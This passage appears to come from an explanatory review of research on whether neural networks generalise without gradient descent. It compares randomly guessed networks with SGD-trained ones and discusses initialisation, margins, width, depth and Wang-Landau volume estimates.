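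The resemblance holds only on average, however. With 43,746 parameters, a typical Random Greedy step is about 209σ long but moves only about 0.8σ downhill. Nearly all of the movement is sideways and random. Some explanations of why gradient descent generalises depend on special features of its steps. For example, Peleg and Hein mention the idea that gradient descent effectively learns within a small subspace of the possible weights. Random Greedy moves in all directions, so it should not share that feature. If it still generalises about as well as SGD, the feature is probably not essential on these tasks. But the results for Pattern Search and Random Greedy do not rule out the possibility that any method which lowers the loss in small steps has a helpful bias.

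### What Chiang and colleagues concluded

Chiang and colleagues mainly argue that, contrary to common belief, networks with more parameters than data can generalise without the optimiser's implicit regularisation. They call the effect "generic", meaning that it does not depend strongly on the choice of optimiser. The slides claim more specifically that volume bias alone allows networks to generalise when there is little data. Chiang's doctoral dissertation, *Reliability of Machine Learning Models in the Real World* (2023), which includes this work, goes further and attributes generalisation "almost entirely" to the architecture.

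Guessed networks that clearly beat both chance and linear models show that networks can generalise without gradient descent, at least on tasks this small. The dissertation's claim also requires the optimiser's contribution to be relatively small. A comparison that first removes differences in normalised loss cannot establish this, because it leaves out whatever SGD gains by reaching lower losses.

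Chiang also saw a possible link to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. The slides compare two decision boundaries, one with more than 10,000 times the volume of the other, and raise the question of whether image-recognition networks are fragile because their architecture favours fragile boundaries. In the dissertation, Chiang suggests that architectural bias might be a crucial factor in this fragility. If so, a better optimiser might not be enough to fix it. Chiang proposed this as future work, and the guess-and-check experiment did not test it.

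Of the experiment's limits, the researchers stress the small amount of data most. Their direct evidence for the volume hypothesis covers at most 32 training images and two classes. In the slides, Chiang and colleagues ask whether volume bias also exists with large training sets, and how to test the hypothesis with more examples and parameters. They also leave open what a larger network's bias consists of and whether it could be transferred to a smaller network.

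## Does the match survive when gradient descent is properly initialised?

The match does not survive, at least on the tasks Peleg and Hein tested in 2024. They repeated the comparison and found that SGD had matched guess and check only because it started from unusually large weights. With a standard range for the starting weights, SGD averaged 96.3% on new images of 0s and 7s, compared with about 83% for guess and check.

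### Why large starting weights stop SGD early

Chiang and colleagues drew every starting weight from the range −1 to 1. Practitioners usually prefer Kaiming initialisation, which uses a narrower range for units with more inputs to keep signals about the same size from one layer to the next. Its usual uniform form draws the weights of a unit with n inputs from the range −√(6/n) to √(6/n). Each unit in LeNet's first fully connected layer has 256 inputs, so its weights would lie between about −0.15 and 0.15.

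In LeNet's five layers, weights drawn from −1 to 1 are on average 2.0, 5.0, 6.5, 4.5 and 3.7 times as large as Kaiming weights. These ratios multiply from layer to layer, so the final scores are about 1,100 times as large. A lead of 0.1 for the right digit with Kaiming weights becomes a lead of about 110 with the original weights.

When the right digit leads by m, the logistic loss falls at a rate of 1/(1 + e^m) as the lead grows. This rate is 0.48 at a lead of 0.1 and about 10⁻⁴⁸ at a lead of 110, which rounds to zero in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. At a lead of −110, when the network is badly wrong, the rate is almost 1. SGD can therefore still correct mistakes, but it practically stops once every training image is right.

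SGD can also stop very close to the decision boundary. A lead of 10 cuts the rate to about 1 in 22,000, yet 10 is a narrow lead for a network whose scores run into the hundreds. This fits Peleg and Hein's finding that, with the original range, SGD produced more small-margin networks than guess and check did. They also tracked the size of the gradients during training and found that, with the original range, the gradients became tiny as soon as the network fitted the data. With Kaiming weights, or a range of −0.2 to 0.2, SGD continued to make progress.

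Large weights only delay the approach to the maximum margin, so these results are consistent with the theorem of Soudry and colleagues about linear classifiers. In the two-example problem from the first section, training from (5, 1) had almost reached the maximum margin by t = 1,000. Starting at (50, 10) gives the same initial boundary with weights ten times as large, but by t = 1,000 the distance to the nearer example has risen only from 0.196 to 0.197. The distances to the two examples do not become nearly equal until t is about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹.

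The scale of the weights makes no difference to guess and check. Multiplying all the weights in one layer of a ReLU network by a positive number c multiplies the scores by c as well:

f(W₁, …, cW_l, …, W_L, x) = c f(W₁, …, W_l, …, W_L, x)

Shrinking each layer to fit the Kaiming range doesn't change which digit gets the higher score. It therefore turns any draw from the original range into an equally likely Kaiming draw that gives the same answers. Guess and check therefore has the same chance of returning any given function under either range.

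This argument is not quite exact for LeNet, because LeNet also has 228 bias terms, which are constants that the units add to their weighted inputs. It also doesn't cover Kaiming weights drawn from a Gaussian instead of a uniform distribution. But Peleg and Hein tried guess and check with three uniform distributions and one Gaussian, and its test accuracy was similar with all four.

### The corrected comparison

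For the main test, Peleg and Hein used each method to find 2,000 LeNets that fit the same eight 0s and eight 7s. SGD made 60 passes through the training set in batches of two images, or 480 updates. The researchers kept the step size fixed and left out common aids to generalisation such as data augmentation and weight decay.

| Method | Initial weights | Average test accuracy | Errors on 2,008 test images |
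|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and check | −1 to 1 | 82.8% | about 345 |
| SGD | −1 to 1 | 83.6% | about 329 |
| SGD | Standard (Kaiming) | 96.3% | about 74 |

SGD also improved considerably with the range −0.2 to 0.2, which differs from the original range only in being five times narrower. Over five layers, this makes the scores about 3,125 times smaller. The problem with the original set-up was therefore the size of the weights, and SGD does not need the exact Kaiming formula to do well.

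The pattern was the same with 4 and with 32 training images. It also appeared on harder pairs of classes: 3s versus 5s from MNIST, and birds versus ships and deer versus trucks from CIFAR-10. For each of these pairs, the researchers used 16 training images and 500 networks per method.

Properly initialised SGD reached normalised losses so low that few guessed networks had comparable ones. Peleg and Hein therefore consider it essentially impossible to compare the two methods within loss bins, as Chiang and colleagues had done. So they also examined SGD networks after a single pass through the data, or eight updates for 16 images in batches of two. These networks had losses similar to those of guessed networks but were still more accurate within the same loss bin.

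SGD helped even at equal loss, which is the most direct evidence against the original finding. It must therefore also favour better networks among those with the same loss. Peleg and Hein show this advantage in a plot but do not quantify it.

The near-tie at 83.6% and 82.8% is odd, because Chiang and colleagues used the same starting range and said in their slides that SGD would have a large advantage without loss bins. Peleg and Hein do not discuss this remark, and the slides don't give the step size or number of updates. Larger steps in Chiang and colleagues' experiments could explain the discrepancy. They move the weights further while some images are still misclassified, so SGD might reach lower normalised losses before the gradients vanish. Differences in the classes or the number of images could also have contributed.

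### Starting SGD from guessed networks

Peleg and Hein also combined the two methods. They used guess and check to find 500 LeNets with Kaiming weights that already classified the 16 training images correctly. These networks averaged 82.5% on the test images. They then trained each network with SGD, which improved almost all of them and raised the average to 95%.

All the networks fitted the data before SGD began, so the gain must have come from training after that point. The original starting range had cut this later stage of training short. Starting from networks that already fitted the data gave SGD no advantage, since the final networks had about the same losses and accuracies as those that SGD found from ordinary random weights.

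Peleg and Hein conclude that networks as good as SGD's occupy only a small part of the volume of fitting networks. The average accuracy of guess and check does not establish this on its own. If 60% of guesses scored 96% and the rest scored 63%, the average would also be about 83%, even though excellent networks would fill most of the volume. The individual results make such a split unlikely, because if most guesses had started at SGD's level, many should have stayed about the same or got worse. A sample of 500 is still too small to measure how small that part of the volume is, since it would probably miss any group that makes up less than about one in 500 networks.

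How much this weakens the volume hypothesis depends on what counts as generalising well. Networks that reach 75% accuracy may well occupy most of the volume, but those that reach 95% do not, and chance alone would rarely lead SGD to one.

### Comparing margins in networks of different widths

Peleg and Hein also dispute Chiang and colleagues' conclusion that wider networks have a larger volume of good minima. They argue that this conclusion depends on how one normalises the loss.

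Ideally, the normalised loss would reflect the margin, meaning the distance from each training image to the decision boundary. Let g(x) be the score of one digit minus the score of the other, so that the boundary is where g is zero. The Lipschitz constant of g, written L(g), is the most that g can change per unit of distance between images. For any point z on the boundary,

|g(x)| = |g(x) − g(z)| ≤ L(g) ‖x − z‖

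so the distance from x to the boundary is at least |g(x)| / L(g). For example, if one digit leads by 3 and the lead can change by at most 2 per unit of distance, the boundary is at least 1.5 units away. Scaling up the weights changes g and L(g) by the same factor, which leaves the ratio unchanged. For a linear classifier through the origin, L(g) is the length of the weight vector, and the ratio is the exact distance.

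It is difficult to calculate L(g) for a whole network. A ReLU network is made of linear pieces, however, so L(g) is the steepest slope of any piece. Peleg and Hein estimate it as the steepest slope at any of the training and test images:

ρ(x) = g(x) / max_z ‖∇g(z)‖

The gradient here is with respect to the pixels, not the weights. Some other image might lie on a steeper piece, so the estimate can be too low. The ratio therefore approximates a minimum distance but doesn't guarantee one. The Lipschitz-normalised loss is the ordinary logistic loss with ρ in place of g.

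Chiang and colleagues had instead divided by the product of the layers' norms, which are known as Frobenius norms. This product is also an upper limit on L(g), apart from constant factors, but often a very loose one. What matters for L(g) is how far a layer can stretch any single input, a quantity known as the spectral norm. If a layer stretches in r independent directions by amounts σ₁, …, σ_r, then

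spectral norm = largest σᵢ
Frobenius norm = √(σ₁² + … + σ_r²)

A layer that scales one direction by a factor of 1 and flattens all the others has a spectral norm and a Frobenius norm of 1. If it scales 100 directions by a factor of 1, its spectral norm is still 1 but its Frobenius norm is 10. Wider layers generally have more such directions, so the product of Frobenius norms can grow even if the boundary doesn't move.

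For random weights, dividing by the Frobenius norms shrinks the typical lead roughly in proportion to 1/√(n₁n₂n₃n₄), where the n's are the numbers of filters or units in LeNet's four hidden layers. These are 1, 2, 20 and 14 at one-sixth of LeNet's full width, and 4, 10, 80 and 56 at four-sixths. The typical normalised lead is therefore about 18 times smaller in the wider network.

A wide network therefore lands in the same loss bin as an ordinary narrow one only if its lead is unusually large for its width. Larger leads tend to go with better test accuracy, so comparing networks within that bin can make wide ones look better even if they are no better on average.

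When Peleg and Hein used the original normalisation, they too found that wider guessed networks did better within a bin. But with the Lipschitz-normalised loss, accuracy within a bin fell as width increased. Either trend can occur even if overall accuracy does not change, so they base their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no normalisation. The original normalisation is still suitable for comparing networks of the same architecture.

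### Width helps SGD but not guess and check

For the width experiments, Peleg and Hein shrank all of LeNet's hidden layers in roughly the same proportion, down to a version with 269 parameters for MNIST. Even the smallest networks could fit any labelling of the training sets, which had up to 32 images for MNIST and 24 for CIFAR-10.

They also tested a multilayer perceptron (MLP) and a small ResNet. The MLP has only fully connected layers, with 120, 60, 30, 12 and 2 units. The ResNet is a convolutional network with shortcuts that carry signals past some of its layers. For each method and training-set size, they found 100 networks that fit the training data, and they repeated this with four different sets of training images.

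The table gives the direction of change in test accuracy as networks became wider or deeper. The researchers plot these accuracies but do not report numerical values.

| Network and classes | Wider: SGD | Wider: guess and check | Deeper: SGD | Deeper: guess and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 0 vs 7 (easy) | Better | Flat | Flat | Worse |
| LeNet, 3 vs 5 (hard) | Better | Flat | Worse | Worse |
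| LeNet, CIFAR-10 pairs (hard) | Better | Slightly better up to one-third width, then flat | Worse | Worse |
| MLP, 3 vs 5 and plane vs frog | Better | Flat | Worse | Worse |
| ResNet, 0 vs 7 and bird vs ship | Better | Flat | Flat or worse | Worse |

SGD also produced networks with larger margins as width increased, whereas the margins of guessed networks grew only slightly. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from the bias of SGD, not from architectural bias. Under guess and check, a LeNet with over 160 times as many parameters did not overfit more, even with no optimiser to guide it.

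The chance that a random guess fits the training data also stayed about the same at every width. This is largely the same result measured another way, because the test accuracy of guess and check determines how fast that chance falls as the training set grows. The agreement is still a useful check on the sampling.

For 0s and 7s, Peleg and Hein extended the experiment to 128 training images. SGD still improved with width, but guess and check did not, so this difference is not confined to the smallest training sets.

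Peleg and Hein also trained the narrowest network on 400 images. It fitted them all and generalised well. Good parameter settings therefore exist even in a very small network, although SGD doesn't find them from only a few images. They ask whether a different optimiser could, in which case networks might not need to be so wide.

The benefit of width counts as an optimiser bias under these definitions because it is absent before training. However, it depends on both the optimiser and the architecture. SGD adds more accuracy in a wide network than in a narrow one, so its contribution cannot be measured once and applied to every architecture.

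Later work suggests that the accuracy of guess and check does not always stay flat as networks get wider. Pakman and colleagues studied ten-class tasks with networks whose weights could only be −1 or 1. Doubling a hidden layer from 64 to 128 units raised the typical accuracy of random networks that fit the training data by 2.1 to 2.4 percentage points on MNIST. On Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, the change ranged from a drop of 0.1 points to a gain of 1.7. Pakman and colleagues attribute the disagreement with Peleg and Hein to the particular networks and datasets. For matrix factorisation, a much simpler kind of model, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that guess and check gets worse as width increases.

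### Depth tends to hurt both methods

To vary depth, Peleg and Hein began with a LeNet at one-third of full width and repeatedly removed its largest layer. For MNIST, this reduced the network from five layers and 4,753 parameters to two layers and 198 parameters. Guess and check always did worse in deeper networks. SGD stayed level or got worse, depending on the network and task. Deeper networks also had smaller margins with both methods.

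The deeper networks also had more parameters, but this is unlikely to explain why they did worse, because guess and check's results hardly changed in the width experiments, which covered a much larger range of parameter counts.

Peleg and Hein attribute the harm from added depth to architectural bias because it affects both guess and check and SGD. This is convincing for the harder class pairs, where both methods got worse. But on 0s and 7s, SGD in LeNet stayed level while guess and check declined, so SGD's advantage grew with depth. By the reasoning they apply to width, this difference would count as optimiser bias. They do say that SGD's preference for simple solutions can compensate for the extra depth on easy tasks. Depth therefore seems to worsen the architectural bias, and how much of the damage SGD can undo depends on the task.

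Random guesses were also less likely to fit the training data in deeper networks. Peleg and Hein take this as a sign that deeper networks produce more complex functions. Another possible reason is that deep random networks more often compute constant functions, as Berchenko's analysis would suggest, and a constant function cannot fit both digits. That would lower the chance of fitting without making the functions more complex, although it wouldn't explain why the networks that do fit are less accurate.

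Peleg and Hein do not claim that depth is harmful in general. Deeper networks often do better with plenty of data, and Peleg and Hein speculate that the same would be true of guess and check, but guessing is too slow to test this. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, an extra layer helped random networks in some cases and hurt them in others. For matrix factorisation, *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that guess and check improves with depth.

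### How much of the original claim survives

The corrected experiment refutes the claim that guess and check generalises about as well as SGD on these tasks. It also contradicts the stronger claim in Chiang's dissertation that generalisation comes almost entirely from the architecture. On the 0s and 7s, properly initialised SGD makes nearly four-fifths fewer errors than guess and check.

But the guessed networks still score 82.8% without gradient descent, where chance would give 50%. Chiang and colleagues were therefore right that networks with far more parameters than data can generalise without an optimiser's implicit bias. A better starting range for SGD doesn't change that, because it doesn't affect guess and check.

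Which of the two biases matters more depends on the measure. Guess and check is 32.8 percentage points more accurate than chance, and SGD adds another 13.5, so the architecture contributes more than twice as much in percentage points. SGD's bias contributes more if the measure is how many times smaller the error becomes. Guess and check cuts the error rate from 50% to 17.2%, a factor of nearly three, and SGD cuts it from 17.2% to 3.7%, a factor of more than four. These figures are for one easy pair of digits and 16 training images, and Pakman and colleagues found that the gap generally narrows with more data.

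Peleg and Hein did not rerun Pattern Search or Random Greedy Search, so step-by-step methods may still share a helpful bias that pure guessing lacks. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, cite the original work for the related concern that research on implicit bias may focus too much on particular pairs of optimiser and loss function.

Chiang and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, and other researchers still repeat their original finding. In January 2025, *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* described guess and check as generalising similarly to gradient descent, "at least on the very simple tasks they tested". In November 2025, well over a year after Peleg and Hein's paper, Fan and colleagues wrote that experiments on small versions of MNIST had "confirmed" the match. Their own results do not rely on the match, because they measure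 the volumes around trained networks rather than guessing parameters.

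## Does the gap close with more training data and more classes?

In Pakman and colleagues' tests on ten-class versions of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the gap between gradient descent and random networks that fit the training data shrank in percentage points but did not close with up to 600 training images. For their basic network on MNIST, it fell from 30.2 points with 30 images to 13.5 points with 600. But gradient descent's relative advantage grew, from an error rate 42% lower than the random networks' to one 54% lower. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks’ Generalizability*, found that typical random networks did better than SGD, and one of their tasks used only 250 MNIST images, which is within Pakman's range. The amount of training data therefore can't fully explain why the studies disagree.

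### How to measure volume without guessing

Peleg and Hein used only two classes, and mostly 32 images or fewer, because guess and check takes too long on anything much larger. Checking every possible network would also take too long, even if each weight could only be −1 or 1. *Density of states in neural networks* (Mele, Menichetti and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a single unit with 100 such weights. The unit has 2¹⁰⁰ possible settings, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and checking one per nanosecond would take more than 10¹³ years.

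Physicists have a similar problem when they estimate the density of states, g, which is the number of arrangements of a material that have a given energy. Low-energy arrangements can be so rare that random sampling never finds one. *An efficient, multiple range random walk algorithm* (Wang and Landau, 2001) proposed a random walk that corrects for this rarity.

The lock with 20 switches from an earlier section shows how the method works. Let the level of a setting be the number of switches in the right position. Only one setting has all 20 right, but 184,756 settings have exactly ten right. A walk that flips one random switch at a time, and accepts every flip, spends most of its time near level 10. In the long run it is at level 20 only once in 1,048,576 steps. Wang and Landau's walk instead accepts a flip with probability

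min(1, g(old level) / g(new level))

The walk always accepts a move to a level with fewer settings but often rejects a move to a level with more. At level 20, for example, every flip leads to level 19, which has 20 settings, so the walk accepts only one flip in 20. As a result, it spends equal time at all 21 levels. Starting from level 10, it reaches the open setting after about 1,000 steps on average, whereas guessing whole settings takes about a million.

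The rule needs g, which is the unknown quantity. Wang and Landau's algorithm therefore estimates g during the walk:

1. Set g to 1 for every level, and set a factor f to e, about 2.718.
2. Propose a small random change and accept or refuse it by the rule above, using the current estimate of g.
3. Multiply g by f for the level where the walk now stands, even if it refused the move, and add one to that level's count of visits.
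4. When the least-visited level has at least 80% of the average number of visits, replace f with its square root and reset the counts.
5. Repeat from step 2 until f is very close to 1.

At first the walk mostly visits the common levels. Each visit raises the estimate of g for that level, which makes the walk less likely to return. The visits even out only when the estimates are proportional to the true counts. A large f gives a rough estimate quickly, and smaller values then refine it.

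The method gives only the ratios of g between levels, because multiplying every g by the same number would not change any decision. For the lock, the known total of 2²⁰ settings fixes the scale. Wang and Landau checked the method on the Ising model, a grid of magnetic spins that each point up or down. Exact counts exist for small grids, and on a 32 by 32 grid their estimates of log g were off by 0.035% on average.

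For a neural network, the levels can be combinations of training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, and g(A, Q) is then the volume of networks with those accuracies. Among networks with perfect training accuracy, the typical test accuracy is the value of Q with the largest g. If g falls quickly on either side of that value, guess and check would almost always return a network with about that test accuracy. Estimating g can therefore predict the result of guess and check without finding a fitting network by luck. Because the walk uses the test labels to choose its steps, it can only measure volumes and can't replace training.

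### A version for continuous weights, and random networks that beat SGD

Yang and colleagues used a variant of the algorithm for ordinary continuous weights, called Wang-Landau molecular dynamics. It treats each parameter as the position of a particle and pushes the particles towards combinations of loss and accuracy that the walk has seldom visited. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, a later paper from the same group, give the equation of motion for a parameter c:

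d²c/dt² = −(∂S/∂ln L)(∂ln L/∂c) − (∂S/∂Q)(∂Q/∂c)

Here L is the training loss and S is the current estimate of the logarithm of the volume, which physicists call entropy. Each step adds a small bump to S at the walk's current position, so S rises there until it pushes the walk elsewhere. Friction and random kicks keep the particles' average speed steady. Test accuracy changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so the researchers use a smooth approximation instead.

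The method uses gradients of the loss, as gradient descent does, but only to move through parameter space efficiently. If the run converges, S corrects for the time the walk spends in each place. Zhang, Shang and colleagues write that other methods could handle only hundreds of parameters, whereas theirs works on a transformer, the type of network behind language models, with hundreds of thousands of parameters. It still takes a lot of compute, about 100 GPU-hours per million steps, and two of the three main runs needed 60 and 80 million steps.

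Yang and colleagues (*npj Artificial Intelligence*, April 2026) applied the method to four tasks, including classification and regression. Among networks with low training loss, they identified the level of test performance that fills the largest volume of parameter space, and compared it with the performance of networks trained in the usual way. On most of the tasks and networks, the high-volume networks did as well or better, a result they call the high-entropy advantage. On ten-class MNIST, with 250 training images and a network of only 362 parameters, the high-volume networks classified about 76% of test images correctly, compared with about 68% for networks trained with SGD.

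An earlier experiment had a similar result. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, trained small networks on 40 points from two interleaved spirals. Networks trained by gradient methods reached 71–78% test accuracy, while typical random networks with the same training loss reached 83–87%.

The advantage over SGD was stronger in narrow networks, and in one of Yang and colleagues' examples it had disappeared by a width of 1,000 units. It may shrink because widening a network improves SGD but hardly affects guess and check, as Peleg and Hein found. It may also shrink because the typical network that fits the training data gets worse with width, as it did in Zhang's spiral experiment.

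These results also depend on how researchers limit the weights. Continuous weights can be arbitrarily large, so the volume is infinite unless the weights are restricted to some region. Zhang, Shang and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on tasks that show grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but generalises only much later. One task, with 67 possible answers, was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 67. The network trained on half of the 4,489 possible pairs. Before they generalised, networks trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, were far less accurate than high-volume networks with the same loss. When the researchers held the overall size of the weights fixed, the AdamW networks were only slightly less accurate. Much of the high-volume networks' advantage on this task therefore came from letting the weights vary in size and from making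 the comparison while the AdamW networks were still improving.

High-volume networks did not always generalise well either. On a harder arithmetic task that AdamW could not learn, they failed too, although some rarer networks reached about 20% test accuracy, compared with 1.5% by chance.

### Ten-class tasks with 30 to 600 images

Yang and colleagues found that typical random networks did better than networks trained by gradient descent, while Peleg and Hein found that they did worse. Pakman and colleagues proposed that the amount of training data explains the disagreement, and tested this with 30, 300 and 600 images, divided equally among ten classes.

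Each weight in the networks is either −1 or 1, so the original Wang-Landau algorithm applies. The base network has six 3-by-3 filters, a hidden layer of 64 units and ten outputs. It has 75,958 weights, which gives 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible networks, a number with 22,866 digits. A deeper version adds a second convolutional layer and has 76,282 weights, and a wider version has 128 hidden units and 151,862 weights.

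Each step of the walk usually flipped between three and nine weights, and at that step size the walk accepted about 40% of its proposals. After every proposal, the program had to reclassify all the training images and 10,000 test images. To save time, the researchers considered only networks with at most five training mistakes and test accuracies in a ten-point-wide band around the peak.

They also split this band among four or six walks with overlapping ranges, using a technique called replica exchange. Vogel, Li and colleagues (2013), in *A generic, hierarchical framework for massively parallel Wang-Landau sampling*, introduced this combination because a walk confined to a narrow range can get trapped. Two groups of networks may have the same accuracy, for instance, but be linked only through networks outside the range. From time to time, two walks whose ranges overlap therefore try to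 swap their networks. If walk i holds network X and walk j holds network Y, they swap with probability

min(1, [g_i(X) / g_i(Y)] × [g_j(Y) / g_j(X)])

where g_i(X) is walk i's estimate for the level of X. This is the ordinary acceptance ratio for walk i moving from X to Y, multiplied by the ratio for walk j moving from Y to X. A series of swaps can carry a network through all the ranges. Vogel and colleagues applied the method to a model protein for which a single walk had not converged within a year of computing time, and every parallel run finished within a month.

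For the base network with 300 MNIST images, Pakman and colleagues used four walks that together covered test accuracies from 62.0% to 71.9%. Each walk's range was about four points wide and overlapped the next by about two points. The researchers shifted the four curves of log g up or down until the curves lined up where the ranges overlapped. The runs with 300 and 600 images took 274 to 645 hours each, and the longest made almost a billion steps per walk.

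For comparison, they trained networks of the same design with BinaryConnect, a method for binary weights. It keeps a continuous copy of each weight, uses only the sign of the copy to calculate the network's output, and applies the gradient to the copy. The table gives test accuracies for the base network. Each GD update used the whole training set, and each SGD update used a small batch.

| Dataset | Training images | Typical random network | GD | SGD |
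|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the advantage of gradient training generally shrinks as the training set grows. In their view, the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce, and architectural bias matters more as data accumulate.

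### Does the advantage of gradient descent really diminish?

Three networks, two datasets and two training methods give twelve comparisons. In all twelve, the gap in percentage points was smaller at 600 images than at 30, with most of the narrowing between 30 and 300. From 300 to 600 images, the gap widened in four comparisons, three of them by about one point or less. The trained networks' accuracies varied by several points, so such small changes may be due to chance. The paper's abstract states that the advantage "generally" diminishes, but the abstract on the conference website omits that qualifier.

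The accuracy gap between the two methods has to shrink if both approach 100%. Suppose one method has an error rate of 40% and the other 20%, and more data cuts these to 10% and 5%. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 5, but the first method still makes twice as many errors as the second.

Pakman and colleagues report the gap only in percentage points. The gap looks different as a ratio of the random networks' error rate to the trained networks' error rate, calculated here from their published accuracies. A ratio of 2 means that the random networks make twice as many errors.

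| Dataset and network | Gap to GD, 30 → 600 images | Error ratio, random to GD | Error ratio, random to SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 → 13.5 points | 1.73 → 2.17 | 1.62 → 1.37 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 → 12.6 points | 1.57 → 1.87 | 1.31 → 1.36 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 → 11.9 points | 1.71 → 2.08 | 1.65 → 1.80 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 → 9.1 points | 1.66 → 1.39 | 1.56 → 1.35 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 → 5.4 points | 1.46 → 1.19 | 1.35 → 1.25 |
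| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 → 11.5 points | 1.72 → 1.56 | 1.62 → 1.58 |

By this measure, GD's advantage grew on MNIST and shrank on Fashion-MNIST for all three networks. SGD's advantage shrank in four of the six cases and grew in two.

The gap on Fashion-MNIST narrows partly because GD fails to improve. When the training set grew from 300 to 600 images, GD's accuracy went from 76.5% to 76.4% in the base network and from 72.8% to 71.0% in the deeper one, while the random networks gained about five and four percentage points. Doubling the data would normally help, so the training settings may have been poor for these cases. Pakman and colleagues used the same learning rate throughout.

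The difference between the GD and SGD columns raises the same concern. GD had the higher average accuracy in 16 of 18 cases, so the advantage here did not come from small-batch noise, which some researchers credit for SGD's good generalisation. In the base network on 600 MNIST images, GD was 6.8 points more accurate than SGD, enough to change whether the error ratio rose or fell. Peleg and Hein had already shown that a poor choice of starting weights can hide most of an optimiser's advantage, and a poor learning rate or batch size might do the same.

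There is still a good case for Pakman and colleagues' reading when judged by how much of the final accuracy random networks can account for. With 30 MNIST images, GD's base network scored 48.7 points above the 10% chance level. The typical random network scored 18.5 points above chance, or 38% of GD's gain. With 600 images, that share was 83%. On Fashion-MNIST, it rose from 44% to 86%. Architectural bias therefore accounts for more of what the network gets right as the data grows, even where gradient descent avoids a growing share of the remaining mistakes.

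Gradient training also needed much less data. In all twelve comparisons, networks trained on 300 images did better than typical random networks that fitted 600.

Pakman and colleagues also found that the peak in g became sharper as the training set grew, so randomly chosen networks that fit the training data became more alike in test accuracy. The peak moved closer to gradient descent's accuracy, but networks far from the peak became rarer. The measurements don't establish how rare it is for a network to match gradient descent, because such networks often lay outside the band that the walks explored. With 300 MNIST images and the base network, the band ended at 71.9%, while gradient descent reached 83.2%.

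### What binary weights leave out

In ordinary networks, much of the optimiser's bias depends on the size of the weights, since small starting weights let SGD keep improving after it has fitted the training data. In a binary network, the weights have a fixed size. BinaryConnect's continuous copies of the weights can change size, but only their signs affect the network's outputs. The gap that Pakman and colleagues measured may therefore be larger or smaller than the gap for ordinary gradient descent.

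The architectural bias may also differ. In ordinary networks, very small outgoing weights help make simple functions common. Restricting those weights to −1 and 1 rules this out, although units can still cancel each other or stay at zero. Pakman and colleagues acknowledge that their networks differ from typical ones and present the study as a way to isolate geometric effects, not as a model of large-scale training.

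The limit of five training mistakes could also cause error. Replica exchange can move a walk out of a narrow band of test accuracies, but no walk could pass through networks with six or more training mistakes. If some fitting networks can be reached from the rest only through those networks, the estimate could miss them. Pakman and colleagues ran the whole procedure four times for the deeper network on 30 MNIST images to show how much the estimates vary, but all four runs would share this limitation.

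600 images are only 1% of MNIST's usual training set. The gap to GD in the base network fell from 30.2 to 16.6 and then 13.5 points, which could fit either a gap that vanishes at 60,000 images or one that levels off at a few points. Typical networks trained on the full dataset misclassify less than 1% of the test images, so even a half-point gap would be a large difference in errors.

### Can the conflicting results fit on one curve?

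The actual training-set sizes do not fit the order in which Pakman and colleagues place the experiments. They put Peleg and Hein's at the low end, Yang and colleagues' at the high end, and their own in between. In this order, random networks would start well behind gradient descent and catch up as the training set grows. But Yang and colleagues' MNIST task had 250 images, which is within the range that Pakman and colleagues tested, and the spiral task had 40 points.

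The table compares the experiments. The last column shows how far the typical random network leads gradient training, so a negative number means gradient training did better.

| Experiment | Training examples | Parameters | Examples per 1,000 parameters | Lead of random networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peleg and Hein, 0 vs 7 | 16 | 43,746 | 0.4 | −13.5 points |
| Pakman and colleagues, ten-class MNIST, GD | 300 | 75,958 | 3.9 | −16.6 points |
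| Pakman and colleagues, ten-class MNIST, GD | 600 | 75,958 | 7.9 | −13.5 points |
| Zhang, spirals (largest network, longest training) | 40 | 258 | 155 | +9 points |
| Yang and colleagues, ten-class MNIST | 250 | 362 | 691 | about +8 points |

The most informative comparison is between the two ten-class MNIST experiments, which used 250 and 300 images. Typical random networks scored about 76% against about 68% for trained networks in Yang and colleagues' tiny network, but 66.6% against 83.2% in Pakman and colleagues' much larger one. Most of the reversal comes from the trained networks, whose scores differed more between the experiments. This agrees with Peleg and Hein's finding that SGD does better in wider networks, and with the disappearance of the high-entropy advantage at a width of 1,000.

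The number of examples per parameter therefore separates these experiments better than the number of examples does, but it doesn't fully explain the results either. The arithmetic task of Zhang, Shang and colleagues used about 2,200 training pairs and hundreds of thousands of parameters. That ratio is close to the one in Pakman and colleagues' 600-image task, yet the high-volume networks were ahead on the arithmetic task.

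Yang and colleagues also required a low training loss, while Pakman and colleagues required only perfect training accuracy. Chiang and colleagues had found that guessed networks with lower normalised loss generalise better. If this holds for Yang and colleagues' networks, requiring a low loss would raise the typical accuracy of the random ones. It would also hide any advantage that gradient descent gains by reaching low losses that random search would rarely find. Pakman and colleagues' comparison includes that advantage, as does Peleg and Hein's comparison of average accuracies.

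The effect of the number of classes is unknown, because none of these studies changed it while keeping the network and the amount of data fixed. Comparisons across studies give different answers depending on how the gap is measured. The gap was 13.5 points in both Peleg and Hein's two-class task with 16 images and the ten-class MNIST task with 600. But the random networks made 4.6 times as many errors as the trained ones with two classes, and only 2.2 times as many with ten. The two tasks also differed in their networks, type of weights and images per class.

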